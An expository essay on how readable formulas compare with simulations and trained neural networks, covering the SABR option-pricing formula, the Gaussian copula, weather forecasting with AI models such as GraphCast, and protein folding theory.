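Traders can also find where Hagan's formula fails without knowing the correct prices. Suppose it prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 12, 8 and 3.5. Someone who buys one call at 90 and one at 110, and sells two at 100, pays 15.50 and receives 16, a gain of 0.50. At expiry this combination, called a butterfly, pays up to 10 if the market price ends near 100 and never requires a payment. The price of a narrow butterfly is in effect the probability that the market price ends near the middle strike, so a negative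 price implies a negative probability.

Hagan's formula produces such prices at low strikes. Choi and Wu trace the problem to the boundary at zero. For most values of β, the forward price in the model can reach zero and must then stay there, but a short-time expansion leaves out the effect of a boundary that the price is unlikely to reach soon. A negative probability therefore shows that the user has applied the formula outside the range where it is valid. Choi and Wu write that hedge funds can exploit mispriced butterflies, so market makers track the strike at which negative probabilities start and often switch to another model below it.

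Mathematicians have also checked the formula itself. In *Fine-tune your smile* (2007), Jan Obłój took the limit as β approaches 1, where the answer was already known, and found that Hagan's general formula did not converge to it. Obłój derived a corrected leading term, though the simplified version of Hagan's formula that most people use does not have the problem. Choi and Wu later derived new versions that are more accurate and stay free of arbitrage down to lower strikes. The readable approximation is still in use, and *From Volatility to Variance* (2026) extends it again for Chinese options.

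The formula's errors also matter less to some users than their size suggests. A trader adjusts α, ρ and ν until the formula matches the quoted prices near the money, then uses it to price the strikes in between. Choi and Wu describe the formula in this case as an interpolation tool. The fitting compensates for much of the error, but the fitted parameters may then be wrong for the SABR model itself.

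### Networks trained on simulations

A neural network can be nearly as fast as a formula and as accurate as a simulation. Jeon and colleagues simulated 480 million training examples for SABR with β = 1, using 500,000 paths for each. Generating the training and test data took about a month on 26 graphics processors. The team estimated that the trained network was as accurate as a simulation with about 13 million paths, though each training example was much less accurate.

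This is possible because the errors in the examples were random, with some simulated volatilities too high and others too low. A smooth function with far fewer parameters than there are examples cannot fit every error, so the best fit passes close to the average of the simulated volatilities, which is near the true value.

The true volatilities are unknown, so Jeon and colleagues tested the network against two sets of examples, one with 500,000 paths per value and one with 12.5 million. The gap between the network and an example combines the network's error with the example's noise. Because the noise shrinks at a known rate as the number of paths grows, they could separate the two by measuring the gap on both sets. The average squared noise in the 500,000-path examples was about 26 times the network's squared error, so a simulation would need about 13 million paths per value to match the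 network's accuracy.

Their method does not detect an error that all the simulations share. Jeon and colleagues avoided finite differences, another standard technique, because its errors all go in the same direction on a given grid, and they expected that a network could not remove them. They argued this mathematically but did not test it. But their accuracy estimate assumes that the simulator has no such bias. If the simulator's time steps were too long, both test sets would be wrong in the same direction and the network would still score well.

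Rensi, Rossi and Bianchetti (2025) trained networks for a wider range of conditions in *Learning the Exact SABR Model*. They simulated about 239 million points, with maturities up to 30 years and β free to vary, which took 25,000 to 30,000 processor-hours. They trained three networks, for short, medium and long maturities, each with about 17,000 adjustable parameters. On new simulated examples, the typical error was 0.25 percentage points of volatility, roughly equal to the gap between buying and selling quotes in the most liquid options of this type. The largest errors came at short maturities and extreme strikes, where the simulated values were also noisiest. Once trained, the networks can fit SABR to a market smile in less than a second.

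Such a network does have something like a regime of validity, because Rensi and colleagues list the range of every input. They set these ranges by fitting the networks to market data and widening any range where a fitted parameter lay near the edge.

Rensi and colleagues then fitted SABR to euro interest-rate options quoted on 30 August 2024, once with the networks and once with an improved version of Hagan's formula. Both fits matched the quotes closely. But when they simulated the model with the formula's parameters, the resulting smile differed from the formula's by about 10% at the longest maturities and lowest strikes. With the networks' parameters, the simulated smile was nearly the same as the networks'. The formula's error may not matter to a bank that only prices ordinary options between quoted strikes, but it should matter if the bank uses the same parameters for products that depend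 on the far ends of the smile.

Bansal and colleagues show the same problem in a numerical method with no readable approximation behind it. They took a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which prices jump, generated 36 exact option prices from known parameters, and tried to recover the parameters with a fast random-feature network. The true rate was 0.10 jumps a year. The network fitted all the prices closely but returned 0.15, and other random starting weights gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.43. When they generated the prices with the same network instead, it recovered every parameter almost perfectly. That result proves little, because the prices then contained the same error as the network used to fit them.

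They used the Black-Scholes formula to solve the problem. An option's payoff has a sharp corner at the strike, which smooth functions fit badly. The Black-Scholes price has the same corner, so they subtracted it and trained the network to fit only the smooth remainder. The pricing error fell about fifty-fold, and the recovered jump rate came within about 1% of the true value. The same subtraction improved an ordinary finite-difference method even more, and that method then beat the network by about two orders of magnitude.

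### Networks that correct the formula

Reghai and colleagues kept Hagan's formula inside the network in a similar way. Their network outputs a relative correction Δ, and the final volatility is

σ = σ_Hagan × (1 + Δ)

They trained the correcting network on 110,000 simulated examples, a tiny fraction of what Rensi and colleagues used. Training took about two minutes on an ordinary processor. They also trained a network that predicts the volatility directly from the same inputs. On held-out examples, the direct network's typical error was 0.0084 and the correcting network's was 0.0041. Adding four quantities from the geometry of the SABR equations, such as a measure of the distance between forward and strike, reduced the correcting network's error to 0.0032. All the networks ran about 10,000 times faster than simulation.

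Users can also inspect the correction. Where Δ is near zero, they can reason with Hagan's formula, and where it is large, they know that the formula and the training data disagree. However, the limits on Δ are loose, allowing corrections of up to 95% in either direction.

The training data came from the simulator that produced the doubtful smile above. Hagan's formula reportedly agrees well with the simulations at the money and much less well on both sides, which is the pattern a wrong slope in the simulator would produce. If the slope is wrong, the network has learned to remove a correct feature of the formula, and its low error on held-out examples shows only that it reproduces the simulator. The noise averages out but the bias remains, as Jeon and colleagues expected. The size of Δ is a reason to suspect such an error, because the correction exceeds 10% in a case where the formula should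 be accurate.

### Testing for arbitrage

Because true prices are unknown, researchers also test whether a network's prices allow arbitrage, which requires no measurements. To test for butterfly arbitrage, they compute prices on a grid of strikes and check that each price is no higher than the average of its two neighbours. For options with different expiry dates, they check that σ²T never falls as T grows, where σ is the implied volatility at a fixed strike and T is the time to expiry. A volatility of 20% for one year gives 0.040, so a two-year volatility of 13%, which gives 0.034, would fail.

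Reghai and colleagues ran both tests on their correcting networks and found no violations, though their butterfly result does not cover the edges of the strike grid. But they used only one set of SABR parameters, and its starting volatility, 0.03, is below every range on which they had trained the networks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the networks behave in ordinary conditions.

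Other networks have satisfied these rules without being trained on them. Brini and colleagues trained one on market prices instead of simulations, using millions of quotes for put options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2022. It has two hidden layers of four units each, about the size of the pendulum network in the first section. They report that its prices are free of arbitrage. In *Finance-Informed Neural Network*, Aboussalah, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network without option prices, by penalising the losses of a trader who hedges with its output. The network came to satisfy put-call parity, an exact rule linking the prices of a call and a put with the same strike. Buying the call and selling the put pays the same as agreeing to buy the asset at the strike, so the two positions must cost the same.

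A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Black-Scholes prices with the wrong volatility contain no arbitrage, and neither do prices from a simulator with the wrong correlation, since they would be correct in some other market. In these cases a person needs to know roughly what the answer should look like, and Hagan's formula is currently the quickest way to find out.

### The Gaussian copula

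A readable formula can also mislead, and the best-known example in finance is the Gaussian copula. In the years before 2008, banks pooled loans or bonds and sold the pool in slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, and the highest lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted together. The price of a tranche therefore depended on how strongly defaults were linked, about which there was little data. In 2000 the statistician David Li, then working in finance, proposed a compact way to calculate it. In the version that became standard, a borrower's chance of default in a given state of the economy is

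p(M) = N{[N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M] / √(1−ρ)}

where p is the borrower's average chance of default, N⁻¹ reverses N, and M is a bell-curve variable for the economy, negative in bad times. One number, ρ, stands for all the links between borrowers. Take loans with a 5% chance of default and an economy so bad that it occurs one time in a hundred (M = −2.33). If ρ is 0.1, about 17% of the loans default. If ρ is 0.3, about 33% do, and if it is 0.6, about 60%.

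The formula passes most of the checks a careful user would try. Defaults are independent when ρ is zero, and the loans default together when it is close to one. Raising ρ moves risk from the lowest tranche to the highest, as it should. These checks could not show that a particular value of ρ was too low for American mortgages, and there was no recent record of a nationwide fall in house prices. Rating agencies used models of this kind to grade securities built from mortgages, and many of the highest-rated tranches later lost heavily.

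One limiting case did reveal a fault. Traders usually assumed that lenders would recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed. On that assumption, a pool can lose at most 60% of its value even if every company defaults, so a tranche covering only losses above 60% carries no risk. Yet in 2008 investors were paying for protection on such tranches. No value of ρ could reproduce the price, as anyone could have worked out from the formula years earlier.

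The people who worked with the formula may not have been misled by it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed bankers and modellers for two articles published in 2014, one of them titled *The formula that killed Wall Street*, after a phrase from the press. They found that many of the specialists knew the model's weaknesses, because they could see what the formula left out, and thought poorly of it. Banks kept it because traders at different firms could use it to quote correlations to each other, because they could use it to hedge, and because a model that everyone accepted let a desk record the profit on a trade at once. One interviewee called it "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

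## Weather: from simplified equations to simulation and learned forecasts

Weather forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows, whereas an option's true value is never observed. Meteorologists have therefore scored their forecasts for decades. In the 1950s they began to move from reasoning with simplified equations to simulation, and since about 2022 they have been adding learned models. The scores show how much forecasters contributed during these changes, but are a poorer guide to how much they understood.

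### Equations a person could reason with

Before computers, a forecaster began with a map of air pressure. Air tends to flow from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the northern hemisphere. Over distances of a thousand kilometres or so the two effects nearly cancel, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure instead of across them. Its speed is then

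V = Δp / (ρ f Δx)

where Δp is the pressure difference over a distance Δx and ρ is the density of the air. The factor f measures the effect of the rotation, which is zero at the equator and grows towards the poles. Suppose the pressure falls by 10 hectopascals over 500 kilometres at 45° north. With a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and f at 0.000103 per second, the wind is about 16 metres per second, or somewhat less near the ground because of friction.

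At 10° north, the same pressure difference would give 66 metres per second, which is stronger than the wind in most hurricanes. Meteorologists judge whether the formula applies by the Rossby number, U/(fL), where U is the wind speed and L the width of the weather system. An ordinary low-pressure system, with winds of about 10 metres per second and a width of about 1,000 kilometres, has a Rossby number of 0.1, and the formula is accurate to roughly 10%. Fifty kilometres from the centre of a hurricane at 20° north, where the wind is 50 metres per second, the Rossby number is about 20 and the formula is useless.

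This balance describes only the present, but in 1948 the American meteorologist Jule Charney published a way to forecast from it, now known as quasi-geostrophic theory. The balanced wind carries warm and cold air from place to place, along with the air's spin. This would soon upset the balance, so air has to rise in some places and sink in others to restore it, and the rising air brings cloud and rain. The theory leaves out fast motions that have little to do with the weather.

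Carl-Gustaf Rossby had found a simpler result in the same spirit in 1939. It gives the speed of the large waves in the westerly winds:

c = U − βL²/4π²

Here U is the average west wind, L is the length of the wave, and β is the rate at which f increases northwards. At 45° north, with a west wind of 15 metres per second, a wave 4,000 kilometres long moves east at about 8 metres per second, or 730 kilometres a day. A wave 6,000 kilometres long hardly moves, so the places under it can stay hot or cold for days. A forecaster who knew the formula could tell without further calculation that a stronger west wind would set the pattern moving again.

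The formula is wrong for the longest waves. For waves 10,000 kilometres long, it gives a westward speed of 26 metres per second, but real waves of that length barely move. Early computer forecasts had the same error because they used the same simplification. George Cressman, another American meteorologist, published a correction in 1958.

British forecasters learned a related theory from Reginald Sutcliffe. It starts from the thickness of a layer of air, such as the vertical distance between the 1,000 and 500 hectopascal pressure levels. Warm air takes up more room, so a map of thickness is also a map of temperature, with each degree adding about 20 metres. Sutcliffe worked out how to use the thickness lines to predict where a low would deepen and which way it would move.

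### From hand calculation to simulation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, had tried to calculate the weather from much fuller equations during the First World War. He worked out one six-hour change by hand and published the result in 1922, a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals at a place where the barometer had hardly moved. Richardson could see that this was absurd, because the highest and lowest sea-level pressures on record differ by little more than 200 hectopascals. Small imbalances between his wind and pressure data had set off the fast waves that Charney's theory later left out.

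Charney's simplification therefore helped make computer forecasting possible. In 1950 he, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann ran one of its simplest forms on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. As computers became faster, weather services went back to fuller equations. The calculations no longer used the theory, but forecasters still learned it in training. Climate scientists kept using simple models alongside large ones, a practice Isaac Held has defended.

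A modern simulation starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, which a weather service makes by correcting its previous short forecast with new observations. The program then solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture in short time steps. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the main simulation uses 137 layers and grid cells about 9 kilometres across (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). The centre also runs an ensemble of 50 simulations from slightly different starting states, because small errors in the starting state grow. If 15 of the 50 bring rain to Paris, the chance of rain is about 30%.

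Nobody can follow the billions of arithmetic steps in a simulation, but forecasters can test its output. They can compare its first hours with satellite images, compare it with other countries' simulations, and use quasi-geostrophic theory to work out why a low-pressure system is deepening. They can also learn where the simulation is weak. Processes smaller than the grid, such as single clouds, need approximate rules, and training material from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, teaches forecasters how the influence of these rules on the forecast changes with the weather.

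### Models trained on past weather

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and computes the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of some 236 million numbers, covering six quantities at 37 heights and five more at the surface for each of about a million points. GraphCast forecasts ten days ahead in 40 of these steps, feeding each output back in as input. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average squared error on ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of the world's past weather, using the years from 1979 onwards.

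GraphCast produces one forecast, while GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces as many as the user wants. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in stages into one possible state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast. WeatherNext 2 varies its forecasts by making small random changes inside the network, and its training scores the whole range of forecasts instead of their average. Google has since published a successor, WeatherNext 3.

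Learned forecasting still involves simulation. ERA5 comes from an older version of the European centre's model, and most learned models still start from a physics-based estimate of the present state.

| | Quasi-geostrophic theory | Simulation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Maps of pressure and temperature | An estimate of the atmosphere's present state | The same estimate, and weights fitted to decades of past weather |
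| What the method computes | How weather systems move and deepen, and where air rises | The state a few minutes later, over and over | The state six or twelve hours later, over and over |
| What a forecaster can check | Every step, by hand | Balance between wind and pressure, satellite images, other simulations, known weak points | Balance between wind and pressure, satellite images, simulations |

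Learned models and simulations are useful as checks on each other. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that the two kinds of model make different types of error, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. The models are only partly independent, because they share starting data. One disadvantage, according to Hogsett, is that forecasters constantly have to work out why an AI model gave the result it did. Research on this is still under way.

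Some forecasters have refused to use the models at all. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) describes a workshop where operational forecasters told a GraphCast researcher that the output had no physical consistency. The researcher offered to optimise for any metric they named. The forecasters wanted wind, pressure and rain to be consistent with one another for uses nobody had listed in advance, such as forestry or water management, and optimising for a list of metrics doesn't guarantee this.

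Researchers can test physical consistency directly. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment on four learned models, including GraphCast. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers replaced one quantity, such as temperature, with its true value and checked whether the model's other quantities also improved. They should improve, because temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another in the real atmosphere. In two general-purpose models, the correction spread to the other quantities in a physically sensible way, even in the tropics, where the balance formula is weakest. The other two models did less well, so forecasters can't assume that a learned model is physically consistent just because its forecasts score well.

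### Snellman's warning

The worry about forecasters is much older than neural-network forecasts. By the 1970s, American forecasters received a local forecast along with the simulation's charts. A statistical program produced it by comparing past simulations with the weather that followed at each station and using the results to correct each new simulation. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, thought this was ruining the profession. Snellman, head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, wrote that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology, and that many did. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He also blamed the incentives, since managers criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance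 and were wrong but seldom praised those who did so and were right.

Some of Snellman's evidence was weak. The national centre's charts improved rapidly after 1958 but stopped improving after 1969. He thought forecasters might have begun to defer to the computer, but he also noted that the simulation had not improved much since 1966. Scores for Chicago slipped for six years and then recovered, and he admitted he would need more information to say why.

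His own region's experiment is better evidence. From December 1975, the region sent every office a weekly ranking of the offices by how much their rain forecasts improved on the statistical guidance. That winter the offices issued the best rain forecasts in the region's history, and their lead over the guidance for the later forecast periods was larger than ever. Forecasters would hardly have recovered lost skill in one winter, so it seems more likely that they had stopped trying. But the evidence covers a single season, and there were no unranked offices for comparison.

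Snellman's figures for airports also show how much the comparison between program and forecasters depends on the score used. Between March and September 1976, the statistical program correctly forecast 11% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while forecasters correctly forecast 28%. For visibility below three miles, the program caught 13% of occasions and forecasters about a third. These conditions matter most to pilots, yet the service's official score rated the two sets of forecasts as about equal.

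He also worried about understanding. He quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met every day to discuss the weather map. They still learned Sutcliffe's theory, but Sawyer wondered whether they acquired "the same insight into the way the atmosphere works". This is one person's impression, and forecast scores cannot test it.

### How much forecasters still added

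Decades later, forecasters were still improving on the simulations. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, examines a US national centre whose staff draw rainfall maps by hand. It uses the threat score, the area where heavy rain was correctly forecast divided by the total area where it was forecast or fell. For an inch of rain in a day, forecasters beat the two main American simulations by 20–40% over two decades, and the European one by 5–15% from 2008 onward. The main American global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, it would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters, close to the 14 years that an earlier study estimated for 2001. The forecasters kept their lead as the model improved, partly because they used it themselves.

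The forecasters' lead disappeared when they were compared with better automatic guidance. Baars, Mass and Albright point out in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that averages of several models had already done well against people in forecasting contests. Novak and colleagues found that the forecasters' rainfall maps were no better than an automatic blend of simulations, corrected for their usual errors, that was ready an hour earlier. The corrected European ensemble predicted maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead better than the forecasters did.

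The same paper has some of the best evidence on whether forecasters notice wrong numbers. When forecasters made small changes to the statistical guidance for temperature, they reduced its error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. So forecasters could often tell when the guidance was badly wrong, but the paper doesn't establish how. They may have reasoned from the weather map, or they may have seen that the European model gave a different forecast, which is an outcome check and requires less understanding.

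### Forecasters and AI guidance

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the center's track forecasts for Atlantic storms beat nearly all the guidance, including the blends that are usually hardest to beat. The exception was Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The DeepMind model also did very well in the eastern Pacific. In slides on Hurricane Melissa, a hard storm to predict, the center's parent agency, NOAA, rates the model as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. By early September 2026, the model was ahead of both the other public guidance and the official forecast on storm tracks, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

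Forecasters did better on sudden strengthening, which is rarer and more dangerous. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the center's forecasters caught more cases of rapid intensification than the models did in the eastern Pacific and also improved on the models' forecasts in the Atlantic. However, the forecasters had seen most of the models' output before deciding, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do without it.

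Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, trained models to predict changes in a storm's strength from 13 standard measurements, then added the text that forecasters had published about the storm. For storms in 2022 and 2023, the average error in the 24-hour wind forecast fell from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The text alone was about as useful as the measurements. But the forecasters wrote at least three hours after the measurements were taken, and they had satellite images and other models' forecasts. Some of the gain must come from this extra information rather than from their judgement, and the experiment can't separate the two.

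AI forecasts aren't better everywhere. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), a British physics-based ensemble beat the European centre's AI ensemble on local temperatures in the UK at every forecast range except five days. Forecasters at the German weather service have compared its AI model with simulations since September 2025, and *AICON* (2026) calls such manual evaluation essential before full operational use.

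None of these studies took the guidance away, so they can't show whether forecasters have lost the ability to work without it. Snellman compared a forecaster who only steps in during emergencies to an athlete who plays in big games without practising. Novak and colleagues cite a similar warning that forecasters may lose their skill at spotting when to depart from guidance. *Navigating Through Turbulence* (2025), on early careers in the field, raises the possibility that AI will take over routine forecasting, which has been entry-level work. If so, the next generation may never acquire the skill, a concern shared by people in other professions.

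### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues published a global test of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), they took the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records for each place. They then compared GraphCast and two other AI models with the European centre's single high-resolution simulation on later weather that broke those records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have limited ability to extrapolate. Their conclusion was plausible, because the pendulum network in the first section also fails outside its training range, while the equations of motion still hold in record-breaking weather.

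All three AI models, though, gave a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 100 summer days have the same outlook, their temperatures average 37.2°C, and the old record is 40°C. The forecast that minimises squared error is 37.2°C for all 100 days, even if some of them break the record.

| Temperature that follows | Number of days | Error of the 37.2°C forecast |
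|---|---|---|
| 36°C | 60 | 1.2° too high |
| 38°C | 30 | 0.8° too low |
| 42°C | 10 | 4.8° too low |

Over the 100 days the errors cancel exactly, but the forecast never reaches 40°C and is 4.8° too low on days that set a record. Even a forecaster who knew the odds perfectly would get this result. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general case, and also that for any given outlook the shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises. An error that grows with the size of the record therefore does not prove a failure to extrapolate.

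Testing only on record-breaking days also rewards bad forecasts. Someone who forecast 42°C every day would be exactly right on the ten record days and at least 4°C wrong on the other ninety. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

The argument comes from statistical theory and is not specific to weather. Atmospheric theory would not have exposed the problem. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass on either side of a town, bringing a wind of 16 metres per second from either the north or the south. The average wind and the average pressure difference are both zero. The balance formula also gives a wind of zero for that pressure difference, so the averaged forecast passes the check even though it describes weather that will not happen.

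Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue on these grounds against comparing an average with a single simulation. A single run is like one of the 100 days picked at random. It will show 42°C a tenth of the time, so it produces records about as often as they occur. That explains much of the first finding, on how often records fall.

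It doesn't fully account for the second, on their size. A day picked at random also averages 37.2°C, whatever the weather is, so on record days a single run should be just as far below the truth on average. Wessel and colleagues found that the European single run was hotter than the ensemble average on more than 80% of record occasions, whereas a random pick would be hotter about half the time. The run must have had some other advantage, possibly its finer grid or the fact that the data they used as the truth came from the same high-resolution model.

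Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much the choice of truth matters by repeating the single-forecast comparison for 2020. They picked out records using ERA5, then measured the errors of two-day forecasts against ERA5 and against the starting data of the high-resolution simulation:

| Typical error on record days | High-resolution simulation | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 2.27°C | 1.42°C |
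| Heat, against the simulation's starting data | 0.87°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind, against the simulation's starting data | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, the most accurate model is the one whose own data are closest to the data used for testing. The two datasets often differ even on whether a record was broken. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 records in ERA5 and 796,000 in the other dataset, with only 317,000 in common. For wind, the simulation is more accurate against both datasets, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' finding may reflect a real weakness in the learned models, although the average-forecast problem still applies to GraphCast.

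### Scoring probabilities

A better comparison uses probability forecasts and scores that forecasters can't improve by exaggerating. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On the 100 days above, the true chance of a record is 10%. Forecasting 10% every day gives an average score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always forecasting 0%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.90 for 100%. Statisticians call the score proper because forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. A related score adds up the Brier scores for the chance of exceeding each possible temperature, and a version for records includes only temperatures above the old record. All days count, so false alarms worsen the score.

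Calibration is a separate requirement. Someone who forecast a 10% chance of a record every day would be calibrated if records fell on 10% of days, even if they couldn't tell a dangerous day from a safe one. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell those days apart.

Biegert and colleagues applied this approach to single forecasts. They used the same statistical method to turn each model's forecasts into probabilities, which in the example would mean learning that "37.2°C" carries a 10% chance of a record. The converted forecasts from GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, were more informative about extremes than those from the high-resolution simulation in most settings. Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how well they would have done in use.

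Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the European physics ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The difference is striking, but the test is weak because it again includes only cases where a record was broken. The Brier score avoids this problem, and on that score, for records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics ensemble and GenCast was 21% better.

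They also tried correcting the physics ensemble with a short formula:

corrected average = a + b × m + a seasonal term

corrected variance = γ + δ × s²

Here m and s² are the average and variance of the ensemble, and the other terms are constants fitted to earlier forecasts for each place. The correction cut the share of missed records to 9–16%, matching WeatherNext 2, but partly by making records seem too likely. For every 100 records implied by the forecast probabilities, 72 occurred with the correction, 97 with WeatherNext 2 and 148 with the uncorrected ensemble. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, so a readable formula recovered more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage.

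The AI models were also ahead when forecasts were compared with thermometer readings, but by less. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10–19% better. The comparison covered only one year and one quantity.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind in the same year. They used thresholds at the old records and in steps beyond them, measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble rose from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Part of this is because the physics ensemble forecast more than eight times as many of these extreme heat records as ERA5 contains. Its model climate differs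 from ERA5's, so the comparison may penalise it unfairly. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the old heat record came from cases where no record fell, so it was mostly better at avoiding false alarms, which is useful but isn't what people usually mean by forecasting a record.

For wind, the AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble shrank as wind speeds went further beyond the old record. In two-day forecasts of winds at the old record, three of the four AI models were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 was about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and only one of the four models was still better. These figures come from 200 cases, many of which are probably neighbouring places in the same storms.

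Neither study settles whether learned models can extrapolate. In July 2022 the temperature in the United Kingdom passed 40°C for the first time, but the training data for GenCast and WeatherNext 2 covered the whole world, including many places where 40°C is common. Wessel and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which is to remove the extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

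## Protein structure: from folding theory to AlphaFold

Unlike meteorologists, biologists had no simplified equations that gave usable predictions before AlphaFold. Their theory explained in outline why proteins fold, but it never accurately predicted the shapes of most proteins. The theory is still useful, because researchers have used it to design tests that AlphaFold fails.

### What folding theory explained

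Biochemists call each amino acid in a protein's chain a residue. The 20 standard types differ in size, in electric charge and in how well they mix with water. In the early 1960s the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and then removed the chemicals. The chain folded up again and the enzyme worked, so the sequence of residues was evidently enough to determine the shape. Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy. This quantity combines the energy of the contacts between atoms with the freedom of movement that the chain loses when it folds. Most biochemists accept the idea, though some dispute it, as in *Is Protein Folding a Thermodynamically Unfavorable, Active, Energy-Dependent Process?*

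Cyrus Levinthal, an American molecular biologist, pointed out later in the decade that a chain has no time to search for this arrangement at random. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, calculate the search time for 100 residues. If each residue can take only two positions, the chain has 2^100 possible shapes, or about 10^30. Trying one every trillionth of a second would take 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe, but real proteins usually fold within minutes.

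The usual answer is that partly folded shapes tend to have lower energy the closer they are to the final one, so the chain drifts towards it like a ball rolling down a funnel. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* credits this picture with resolving the paradox. Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that a funnel alone isn't enough, because the folding time depends on the height of the energy barrier the chain has to cross. They estimate that height for conditions in which folded and unfolded chains are equally stable.

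Suppose the chain folds by adding one residue after another to a compact folded part. Each new residue loses its freedom of movement but gains contacts with its neighbours, and the two effects nearly cancel. Residues at the surface of the folded part still lack some of their eventual neighbours, however, so the surface has an energy cost. The volume of the folded part grows with the number of residues L, and its surface therefore grows as L^(2/3). Because the time to cross a barrier rises exponentially with the barrier's height, the folding time is

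t ≈ τ × exp[(1 ± 0.5) × L^(2/3)]

where τ, the time one residue takes to join, is about 10 billionths of a second. For 100 residues, L^(2/3) is 21.5 and the middle estimate is 23 seconds. The range runs from half a millisecond for simple folds to 12 days for folds with many loops sticking out of the half-built core. In water, where the folded state is more stable, folding can be up to 100,000 times faster.

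A biochemist can use this formula to estimate how folding time changes with length and explain why. By the middle estimate, a chain of 200 residues takes about 300,000 times as long to fold as one of 100. But the formula is only a rough guide to any single protein, and it doesn't predict the protein's shape. It works better when the shape is already known. The correlation between predicted and measured folding times, on a logarithmic scale, rises from 69% to 87% when the formula accounts for the distance along the chain between residues that touch in the folded protein.

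### Why the theory did not give shapes

In principle, Anfinsen's hypothesis also lets chemists predict a protein's structure by calculating the energy of every arrangement and finding the lowest. They use approximate energy functions called force fields, which treat bonds as springs and add up the attraction and repulsion between atoms. But a folded protein is only a few kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, a small difference between large numbers. If the difference is 5 kilocalories per mole for a protein of 100 residues, an error of 0.05 per residue in favor of the unfolded chain would cancel it. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* notes that even minor errors could mean that the true shape no longer has the lowest energy.

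Simulating the folding also takes a lot of computing. At each step, a program calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms to where they would be a few millionths of a billionth of a second later. The fastest-folding proteins take microseconds to fold, which requires hundreds of millions of steps. D. E. Shaw Research built a special computer, Anton, for such simulations, but it could simulate only small proteins for long enough to see them fold.

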